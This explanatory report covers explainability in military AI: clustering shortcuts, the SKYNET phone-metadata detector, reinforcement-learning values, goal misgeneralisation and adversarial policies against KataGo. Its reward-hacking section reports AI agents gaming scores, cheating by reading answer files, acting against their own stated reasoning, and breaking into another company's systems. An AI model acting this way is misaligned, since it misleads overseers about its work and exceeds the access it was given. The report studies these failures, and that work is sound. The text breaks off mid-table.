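They also tested general-purpose models on everyday pictures. In each case, they trained a simple classifier on the model's features, then changed the test pictures so that a suspected cue no longer helped. For trucks, they added a logo to every picture. For fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the types of fish.

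| Model supplying the features | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo on every picture | Fish: original | Fish: only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The supervised network was generally steadier. But SimCLR and the similarly trained Barlow Twins barely reacted to the logos, and their weakness was instead people in the images. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such flaws come more from how a model learns than from the data. If so, collecting more pictures of the same kind may not fix them.

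Another experiment concerned anomaly detection, the kind of method that flags an unusual ship. A program scored pictures of factory products by how far they were from pictures of flawless ones. It missed 4% of defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out fine speckle, the program missed 26%, because it had been relying partly on the speckle. An armed force could have the same problem after a camera upgrade, since even a cleaner image is a distribution shift. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), every model tested relied on irrelevant cues in at least some cases.

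Kauffmann and colleagues did not test clustering, and all their data were images. Still, a program that clusters learned features uses the same kind of distances, so it could easily have the same flaws. Suppose one model of drone stamps the time in the corner of every picture. The program might then group vehicles by which model of drone photographed them. Testing the program on held-back pictures would not reveal the mistake, because those pictures would have the stamps too.

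### From a group to a suspicion

Suppose a clustering program has sorted a region's mobile phones into eight groups. Phones in the sixth group travel often, make few calls and are usually off at night. This describes only behaviour. An analyst who names the group "suspicious" adds a claim about people's intentions, which nobody measured. The group might contain couriers for an armed organisation, along with lorry drivers, travelling traders and reporters. A colleague who later sees a phone marked "suspicious" may think the label is a finding.

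An error-prone label does most damage when the people sought are rare. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. A detector catches 99% of the targets and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags

0.99 × 100 = 99 real targets

and

0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 other people.

Only about 9% of the people flagged are targets, even though both error rates look low. For half of the flagged people to be targets, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. This is the base-rate problem, and it affects any detector, however it was trained. The problem is usually worse for a cluster that an analyst has named, because nobody has measured the two error rates.

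The best-documented military or intelligence example is SKYNET, the US National Security Agency programme for finding al-Qaeda couriers from phone records in Pakistan. Its classifier was supervised. The evidence comes from NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), leaked slides that The Intercept published in May 2015.

The analysts had about 55 million phones to search, 80 measurements of calling and travel behaviour, and seven known courier phones. They did use some unsupervised learning, and one slide shows a hierarchical clustering in which the known couriers "mostly stay together". This shows that the couriers resembled one another, but not that other people who resembled them were couriers.

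To build the detector, the analysts first averaged the behaviour of the known couriers and looked for phones close to the average. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, this method gave false alarms for at least 20% of other phones. They then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each case, to tell the couriers from 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They tested it by leaving out one courier at a time and checking whether it could find that courier. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.18%, again at a setting that missed half of the couriers. When the analysts added more phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%.

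Across 55 million phones, even these small rates produce many false alarms. The 0.18% rate gives about 99,000, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated, and the lower rate gives about 4,400. (SiliconANGLE (2016) mistakenly paired 99,000 with the lower rate.) If Pakistan had 100 such couriers, a number chosen only for illustration, the improved detector would find about 50 of them among roughly 4,450 flagged phones.

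Even the error rates are uncertain. The analysts estimated the miss rate from only seven phones. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% on a test set of 100,000 phones is about eight phones, so a few more false alarms would have changed the rate considerably. The analysts also assumed that none of the randomly chosen phones belonged to a courier. This was probably almost true, but the assumption can make a detector look slightly worse than it is.

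The NSA analysts were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, whereas a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one. This is decent evidence that the program had found something. But a phone under surveillance does not necessarily belong to a courier, so the comparison partly measures agreement with earlier suspicions, including mistaken ones.

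One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the highest-scoring person among those who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide lists Zaidan as both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. SiliconANGLE includes Zaidan among the people wrongly labelled. A reporter who covers armed groups may well travel like a courier, so the program could have identified the travel pattern correctly even though the label was wrong.

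It is unclear whether SKYNET contributed to anyone's death. A 2016 commentary on the slides, summarised in the Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, quotes a former director of both the CIA and the NSA as saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark is evidence that phone records helped to select people for strikes. But the slides describe an experiment and never mention strikes, and according to Popular Science, outsiders do not know whether the NSA later refined the system or abandoned it.

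In "signature strikes" in Pakistan, the United States attacked groups whose behaviour indicated that they were probably militant, without knowing who the individuals were. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the US research organisation CNA, reports that such strikes inadvertently targeted noncombatants, including several hostages. Lewis warns that machine learning could make this kind of targeting more opaque, and recommends that policies rule out using AI for it. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and a label such as "suspicious" does not make that distinction.

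The same kind of analysis can also protect civilians. According to Lewis, international forces in Afghanistan devoted more surveillance to learning what was normal in a place so that they would be less likely to mistake regular activity for a threat. They used patterns as a reason to hold back. Soldiers who err in that direction may overlook a real attacker, but they do not treat an unusual routine as grounds for killing someone.

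### Describing groups with simple cuts

One way to make a clustering explainable is to allow only groups that people can describe. In ordinary k-means, the border between two groups of data with 80 measurements might depend on a weighted sum of all 80, and few people could say what that sum means.

Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a simpler form in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020). Their threshold tree uses yes-or-no questions, each about one measurement, to assign every item to a group. For k groups, it needs k − 1 questions. For the four tracks in kilometres, "Did the vehicle drive more than 41 km?" is enough.

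To build a tree, the program starts from an ordinary clustering and divides the centres into two groups, using the cut that separates the fewest items from their own centre. It repeats this within each group until every centre has its own branch. Items on the wrong side of a cut have to join a more distant centre, which increases the overall distance between items and their centres.

The price of explainability is the cost, meaning the looseness of the groups, of the best tree divided by the cost of the best unrestricted clustering. A price of 1 means that the tree's groups are just as tight. Nobody can calculate a loss of accuracy in the usual sense, because there are no correct labels.

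Theorists have worked out how high the price can go in the worst case. For k-medians, a relative of k-means that adds up distances without squaring them, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that it is never more than

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)).

With five groups, the bound is about 3.08. It comes from a simple procedure that chooses cuts at random from those that separate centres. The bound grows roughly like the natural logarithm of k, the number of groups, and on some data sets no tree can do much better. *SpEx* (2025) also describes this bound as tight.

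For k-means, requiring an explainable clustering can increase the error by a larger factor in the worst case. The method of Dasgupta and colleagues guaranteed only that this factor grew no faster than k². Gupta and colleagues lowered the bound to a multiple of k ln ln k, and it was already known that some data sets force a factor proportional to k. These two bounds are close, since ln ln k is still below 2 when k is 1,000. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) describes them as the sharpest known at the time.

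Gupta and colleagues note that practical data are often easier than the worst case and allow good trees. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) relates the quality of a tree to an explainability-to-noise ratio for the data. Some researchers have also loosened the definition of an explainable tree. *SpEx* cites a proof that, under one looser definition, a tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though such a tree is arguably less explainable.

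People can understand a threshold tree only as well as they understand the measurements it uses. A commander can interpret "more than 41 km" but not "feature 317 above 0.42", even though both have the same form. Threshold trees therefore offer little help when the features come from a neural network.

### Tracing a group to its features

For learned features, researchers can leave the clustering as it is and work backwards from the result. In k-means, an item belongs to group 1 rather than group 2 because it is closer to the first centre. The contribution of measurement i to that result is

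(xᵢ − μ₂ᵢ)² − (xᵢ − μ₁ᵢ)²

where μ₁ᵢ and μ₂ᵢ are the values of that measurement at the two centres. A positive total across all the measurements puts the item in group 1.

For track A in kilometres, distance contributes 41² − 1² = 1,680 and stops contribute 4² − 4² = 0, so the grouping depends entirely on distance. In hundreds of kilometres, distance contributes about 0.008 and stops contribute 64. An analyst who expected both measurements to matter would see at once that something was wrong with the units.

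Multiplying out the brackets cancels the xᵢ² terms and leaves a weighted sum plus a constant, which a neural network layer can calculate. A further step can pick out the closest rival group. Engineers can attach both steps to the end of the network that supplied the features, then pass each contribution back, layer by layer, to the pixels of the original picture.

Kauffmann and colleagues did this for their factory detector. They rewrote it as a layer that measures a picture's distance to each flawless picture, followed by a layer that approximates the smallest distance. They then divided each anomaly score among the flawless pictures, giving most of it to the nearest, and divided those shares among pixels and levels of fine detail. This showed that the detector relied on speckle.

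The researchers used this finding to repair the detector by adding a blur at its input, so that it could no longer use the speckle. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80 after the software change, and the blur raised it to 0.93. They also removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, which raised accuracy on trucks with added logos from 80.5% to 85.0%.

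These are strong results, but the researchers could recognise speckle and logos as irrelevant. It would be harder to judge an explanation that a phone was assigned to a group because of its movements on Thursday nights. Even if the explanation were correct, the analyst would still have to find out what the owner does on Thursday nights.

### Checking whether the groups hold up

Resampling tests whether a grouping depends on which data happened to be in the sample. Suppose an analyst draws 800 of 1,000 vehicle tracks at random, clusters them, and repeats this 100 times, recording how often each pair of tracks ends up in the same group. If two tracks share a group in nearly every run that includes both, the program is treating them consistently. If they share a group in only half of those runs, the border between them is probably arbitrary. This test should expose results like the near tie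 among the standardised tracks, which a single stop could reverse.

A stable group can still be meaningless. If the analyst enters distances in kilometres, the program may group trips into short and long in every run, even if stops were what mattered. A group based on time stamps would also reappear, because the stamps are in every sample.

To check whether a group's name is accurate, analysts need evidence from outside the data that produced the group. They could pick 50 phones at random from the "suspicious" group and investigate the owners by other means. If four were couriers, the best estimate would be that 8% of the group are couriers, with a plausible range of about 2% to 19%. That would show that the name was wrong for most of the group. It would not identify the other couriers, so acting against a particular person would still require evidence about that person. Lewis similarly calls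 black-box targeting ethically problematic "without independent verification".

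## Why is it hard to say why a reinforcement-learning system acted as it did?

A reinforcement-learning (RL) policy normally outputs an action without a forecast of what is likely to follow. Explaining the action requires that forecast, because reward depends on whole sequences of actions. Unlike clustering, which has no correct answers to check against, RL has a reward score, so people can always point out that similar actions earned reward in training, but this explanation is not very informative.

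"Why did it do that?" can also be a question about one action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses this distinction to sort more than 250 papers.

### A supply vehicle with two routes

An RL program, or agent, makes its decisions in sequence (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). At each step, the agent starts in a state, which is the current situation. It takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state.

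Suppose an uncrewed vehicle has to carry supplies from a base to a depot, and a delivery earns 10 points. The valley road leads to a bridge that is open eight days out of ten. If the bridge is open, the vehicle reaches the depot on its second step, and if not, the trip ends with no points. The ridge track always leads to the depot, but it takes three steps, and the vehicle loses 1 point for the fuel it uses on the first.

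Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor, γ, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the ridge track returns −1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. The valley road returns 9 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, which averages 7.2. An action's value is this average return, so a policy that picks the highest value takes the valley road.

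Nobody has to list every possible future to calculate a value. The value of an action is the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This is the Bellman equation, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a recursive relationship. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The average covers the different states that might come next. For the vehicle, the equation gives this table:

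| State | Action | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Take the valley road | 7.2 | 0 + 0.9 × 8 |
| Base | Take the ridge track | 7.1 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 |
| Bridge | Drive on | 8 | 0.8 × 10 |
| Ridge | Drive on | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 |
| Pass | Drive on | 10 | 10 |

An officer who wants to know why the vehicle took the valley road can follow the rows. Saving a step and a point of fuel outweighed a one-in-five chance that the depot would get no supplies. The officer can also work out that the vehicle would switch to the ridge if the bridge were open on fewer than about 79% of days. The numbers 7.2 and 7.1 alone show none of this and make the routes look almost interchangeable.

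### Learning the values by trial and error

The vehicle does not start with this table, and it has no information about how often the bridge is open. In Q-learning, a common training method, the table starts with arbitrary values and the program repeats a loop:

1. Choose an action, usually the one with the highest value so far but occasionally another, so that no route goes untried.
2. Take the action and record the reward and the next state.
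3. Calculate a target, which is the reward plus γ times the best value in the next state.
4. Move the old value part of the way towards the target.
5. Continue from the new state until the trip ends, then start another trip.

Saulières writes the update in steps 3 and 4 as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α, the learning rate, sets how far the value moves. Suppose every value starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the vehicle takes the valley road and finds the bridge open. Choosing the valley road brought no immediate reward and led to a state whose value was still zero, so its own value stays at zero. The value of driving on at the bridge rises from 0 to 5. Only on a second trip does the choice at the base gain any value, rising to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Success therefore takes several trips to affect the earliest decisions. If the vehicle keeps trying both routes and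 α shrinks gradually, the values settle close to those in the table. The finished 7.2 carries no trace of the trips that produced it.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

A vehicle that steers by camera cannot use a table, because every possible picture would need its own row. A greyscale picture 100 pixels on a side, with 256 shades, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions. Engineers instead train a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the picture. The loop stays much the same, except that step 4 slightly adjusts the network's weights instead of changing one table entry.

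The network's great advantage is that it can produce an estimate for a picture that never came up in training. But the table had rows that a person could follow from the 7.2 at the base to the 8 at the bridge, and the network has none. Its 7.2 comes from a long calculation on pixels, and no part of that calculation need correspond to a bridge. The estimates also contain errors. If they are typically off by 0.3, a gap of 0.1 between the estimates for two actions may be due to chance in training.

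*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated drone with two paths. One has four coins worth 1 point each, which the drone collects one after another. The other has a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the paths' values are 3.52 and 3.26 respectively. Each value is the sum of the discounted rewards expected at each step, but nobody can recover the separate rewards from the total.

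Their remedy is to train the network to output the expected reward for each step. The supply vehicle's network would give 0 and 7.2 for the valley road, and −1, 0 and 8.1 for the ridge track. The officer could then see when the points should arrive, but not directly how likely they are, because a guaranteed 8 points and an 80% chance of 10 would both appear as 7.2. Someone who knew that every delivery earns exactly 10 points could calculate the probability. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the forecast by type of reward, which would separate fuel from deliveries.

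Many policies choose actions without comparing their estimated values. In a common design, one network outputs a probability for each action, and a second network, the critic, forecasts the return. Training makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic forecast. After training, a vehicle using this design needs only the first network, so there may be no value estimates to inspect.

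### Which action deserves the credit?

Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023) write in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the feedback on most real decisions is late, noisy and gives almost no information about causes. One minute of an AlphaDogfight contest contained 3,000 control decisions, and most of them might have come before either aircraft damaged the other.

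If the agent wins a fight, perhaps a few dozen of its decisions made the difference, but simple training methods make every decision it made in that fight more likely. The useful decisions stand out only over a great many fights, because they occur more often in wins than in losses. A habit that neither helps nor hurts may persist indefinitely, so a particular roll that an analyst is trying to explain may have had no purpose.

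### The hide-and-seek experiment

Self-play adds another difficulty, because there may be no human example to compare a tactic with. It also creates what *Learning to Play* (2026) calls a natural curriculum, which runs from easy to hard without anyone planning the lessons.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known demonstration in a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. For the first 96 of each game's 240 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. Agents received a penalty for leaving the arena,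 but no reward for using boxes or ramps.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
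| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Surfing worked because agents could push themselves even when not touching the ground, so a seeker that stood on a box and gripped it took the box with it. The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. OpenAI, the company where most of them worked, wrote that there were strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

People could easily explain these strategies after watching them, but the reward was a much poorer guide to what the agents had learned. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Even when a reward has no flaw for an agent to exploit, it specifies only what earns points and does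 not reveal what the agent has learned to do to earn them.

The hiders also learned to share the work, often fetching one box each. During the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Every agent ran a copy of the same network on its own observations, so none had a fixed role, and who fetched which box depended on where the agents and boxes were. An investigator with only one agent's log might not realise that the agent had ignored a nearby box because a teammate was about to take it.

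Unlike the agents, the critics used in training had access to the full state of the game. Training could therefore favour an action because of something the agent could not see. Baker and colleagues did not establish how far any one agent represented the team's plan.

### Moves that experts could not explain

Experts in a game sometimes cannot explain a move that a program has learned, even as they watch it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of such surprises, including one about a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line in a way that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo and was watching with colleagues in London, recalls that "many of us could not explain it". They spent the next hour or two discussing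 what the plan might be. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players now consider it reasonable.

Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot exchange messages. When it played Germany, usually a land power, it built fleets that were little use for defence and left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, found this extremely unintuitive but very effective. He thinks most French players did not attack because a Germany with fleets did not seem to threaten them. His explanation of the tactic's success is plausible, but it is based on watching games and does not establish what the network computed.

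Dharna and colleagues note that RL agents tend to pursue a high average reward with little margin for bad outcomes, whereas human experts often give up some of the average for consistency. The supply vehicle made the same trade when it took the valley road.

More recent evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess through self-play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted patterns from inside the network and kept those that another program could learn and that were absent from human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these patterns before and after studying examples. The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that their scores ranged from 0% to 38% before and from 42% to 58% after.

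Four players are too few to measure the size of the gain, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what a policy has discovered. These players still failed at least four puzzles in ten. The study also kept only patterns that could be taught to another program, so it provides little evidence about the others.

Self-play of this kind has become cheap. A program called Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), and beat a four-time world champion at Stratego, a board wargame with hidden pieces, by 15 games to 1 with four draws. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars. Nobody could read through all the self-play games to find out where a tactic came from.

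### Is a frozen policy open to inspection?

A frozen policy is much easier to investigate than one that keeps learning. Engineers can inspect every weight, replay any decision exactly, and change the input to see what the policy would have done instead. No commander can do this with a human pilot. But someone still has to turn the weights into an explanation, and this has proved difficult even for a network that plays a small puzzle game.

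In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets without getting them stuck. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of 1.29 million weights that had learned the game by RL. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. The researchers could use numbers from inside the network to predict the direction of box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

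The researchers also investigated why the agent sometimes walked in circles, often at the start of a level, which lost it points and changed nothing on the board. Its internal plan changed 60% faster during these loops. They concluded that the loops gave the network extra time to calculate before it made a push it could not undo, a reason nobody could have found by studying the board.

The same researchers thought, with low confidence, that the network did not choose between rival plans by comparing them. A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) changed that explanation after a more detailed study of the same network, with the same weights. It reported a mechanism that does something close to comparing plans. The network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when two routes conflict, the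 stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The 2025 study also found that the part of the network holding the plan did not represent the penalty for each step. The agent usually took the shorter of two routes because the network extends routes a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. The step penalty probably explains why training led the agent to take short routes, but not how the network chose them.

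The network plays a game with four possible moves on 64 squares. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of its working memory and could not label 21 of them. To their knowledge, nobody has described a network of this complexity in more detail.

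## Why do trained systems do things their builders did not foresee?

A frozen policy that runs without randomness always gives the same output for the same input. This is hard to reconcile with the common idea that AI is unpredictable by nature. Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, called AI "fundamentally unpredictable", partly because even the programmers of AlphaGo, which plays Go, did not know the rules it used to choose its moves.

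Even repeatable systems surprise their builders, because builders cannot test every situation in advance and because training may have taught the system something they did not want. Opponents, other automated systems and continued learning cause further surprises.

### A drone that never finishes its mission

Suppose the builders of a patrol drone give it 1 point for every step in which it holds a contact, meaning that it keeps a detected vehicle in view. They give it 10 points for finishing the mission by bringing its pictures home, which ends the flight. The discount factor is 0.95, so each step of delay makes a point worth 5% less. A drone that goes home at once earns 10. A drone that circles over its contact for ever earns

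1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

so training favours circling. The drone will not go home after a while, either. Holding the contact for n steps and then finishing earns 20 − 10 × 0.95ⁿ, which is about 14 after ten steps and keeps rising with every further step.

The builders probably thought of 10 as a large bonus and 1 as a small one, and never added up the small ones. They may also have left fuel out of the simulator. A reviewer who saw only the list of rewards could not have predicted the circling, because it also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.8, circling earns only 5, and the drone flies straight home under the same rewards.

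Changes meant to fix the reward can introduce new faults. If finishing earns 30, the drone goes home at once and watches nothing. The builders could instead award points only for the first eight steps on a contact. The best plan is then to watch for eight steps and go home, which earns 13.4 and is what the builders wanted. But if the count restarts whenever the drone loses its contact and finds it again, and this takes only one step, the drone can earn 18.2 by repeatedly losing and finding the contact.

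Researchers call this reward hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines it as any behaviour that raises the proxy reward used in training but lowers the true reward, a hypothetical score that the builders would be happy to maximise.

In a well-known case from 2016 that closely resembles the circling drone, an agent in a speedboat racing game drove in loops to collect bonus points and never finished the course. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a white paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also describes an agent in a Road Runner game that learned to get itself killed on the first level because it could score more points there than on the second. Anyone watching these games could see that something was wrong, but this is harder to see when the output is a long document or a piece of software.

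### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now use RL to train language models to carry out long tasks on computers, and some of these models have learned to pursue the score instead of doing the work, which is called reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 eventually did this in every run of one research-engineering task. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in the research-engineering tasks as in another set of tasks. The model could see the whole scoring function in the research-engineering tasks, which may have made it easier to bypass, but METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder.

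Some evidence suggests that RL itself makes the problem worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, and a version with further RL training 13.9%. This is one comparison within one family of models, and the survey treats it as only suggestive.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine current AI agents on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. In one task, the agent had to use the contents of a photograph to work out where it was taken, but the photograph's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. An agent counted as cheating only if it tried to read the file. Average cheating scores across ten categories of task ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, though one category measured flattery on a different scale. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit original work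 often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and one model scored higher with the reminder.

In their tests, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases when it ran inside its maker's own software and in 97% when it ran inside a general-purpose alternative. An armed force that tests a model and then connects it to different software may therefore get very different behaviour. Claude Opus 5's stated reasoning was a poor guide even to its next action in a protein-design task, where it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs and then opened the file.

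Better models still have this problem. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found.

The tests used planted temptations, but similar behavior has occurred without them. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. In another 2026 incident, OpenAI agents being evaluated with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

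More RL does not necessarily correct behavior that developers did not foresee. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models playing small grid games earned high visible rewards but did poorly on hidden safety objectives, and RL did not correct this. That is unsurprising if the hidden objectives had no effect on the reward. Similarly, if developers rewarded a chatbot that helps select targets for writing target files that pass a checklist, it might learn to write files that pass whether or not the targets are real.

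### A good reward and the wrong goal

A system can also go wrong when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

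In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what its builders rewarded. In one case, going right and getting the coin earned an agent the same points during training, so it could not learn the difference from the reward.

Suppose a surveillance drone learns to follow armoured vehicles in a simulator where the armoured vehicle always leads the convoy. It may learn to follow whatever is in front. On a real road with a bus at the front, it would follow the bus competently, so the fault would be less obvious than if the drone had crashed.

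This problem differs from reward hacking in how the system scores. The circling drone scores highly by its builders' own measure, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin moves. Builders who kept calculating the reward after deployment could therefore catch the CoinRun agent's fault but not the circling drone's. In the field, however, there may be nobody to report that a drone is following the wrong vehicle.

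Langosco and colleagues found several versions of the problem. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze was later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, agents earned points only for opening chests, each of which required a key. The agents had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

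They also made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level passable. The agent went through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But its critic, the network that forecasts the return during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. An analyst who used the critic to explain the agent would have concluded that its goal was to reach the wall, although its behaviour better fitted a goal of moving right.

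In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But these researchers knew which feature to vary, whereas the drone's builders would first have to realise that the order of vehicles in a convoy mattered.

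### New weather, new sensors and new habits

CoinRun is a special case of distribution shift in which the agent stays competent. Often the skill fails too, and the system gives no warning, because a neural network produces an output for any input. A deliberately simple recogniser shows how this happens. It uses only an object's length L, in metres, and calculates the probability that the object is a truck as

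1 / (1 + e^(5 − L))

A simple classifier trained on pictures of cars and trucks between 3 and 8 metres long gives a 6-metre truck a 73% probability of being a truck. It gives a 15-metre barn, which is unlike anything in its training data, a probability of 99.995%. The formula measures how far an object is from the border between cars and trucks, so it cannot show that the object is neither. Larger networks are less crude, but Eckersley warns that they too are typically poor at estimating their own certainty.

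For a military system, the change might come from a new sensor, the weather or the enemy, who might start moving at night or mixing military trucks with civilian ones. Armed forces can prepare for new sensors and weather by collecting data in peacetime, but data on how an enemy will behave in a future war is much harder to collect.

A system trained on varied data may still behave unexpectedly if later tests are narrow. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Engineers who repeatedly adjust it to do well in those tests may make it worse in the tropics, even though its original training covered them, and nobody would notice until someone used it there.

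RL policies have an additional difficulty because each action affects the next input. Misreading one picture does not affect a recogniser's next picture, but a flight policy that makes a bad turn may end up at an angle that did not occur in training, where its next turn is likely to be worse. At the pace of the AlphaDogfight Trials, 100 steps take two seconds. If a policy has a 1% chance at each step of entering a situation it cannot recover from, its chance of doing so within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

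### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

An opponent, unlike the weather, can search for a drone's weaknesses. The best evidence on what such a search can find comes from KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to the weights.

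The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead. Its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that blocked this adversary's strategy, and trained a second adversary. The second won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Both adversaries win by leading KataGo into blunders, and both lose to human amateurs.

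KataGo mostly played against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot will not take advantage of it. Training this way can therefore leave a weakness in place, even though idealised forms of self-play lead, in theory, to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

KataGo's developers responded by having it practise from positions in which it was weak. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an adversary alternately over nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program to the level of top human players using a different network design, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

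| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
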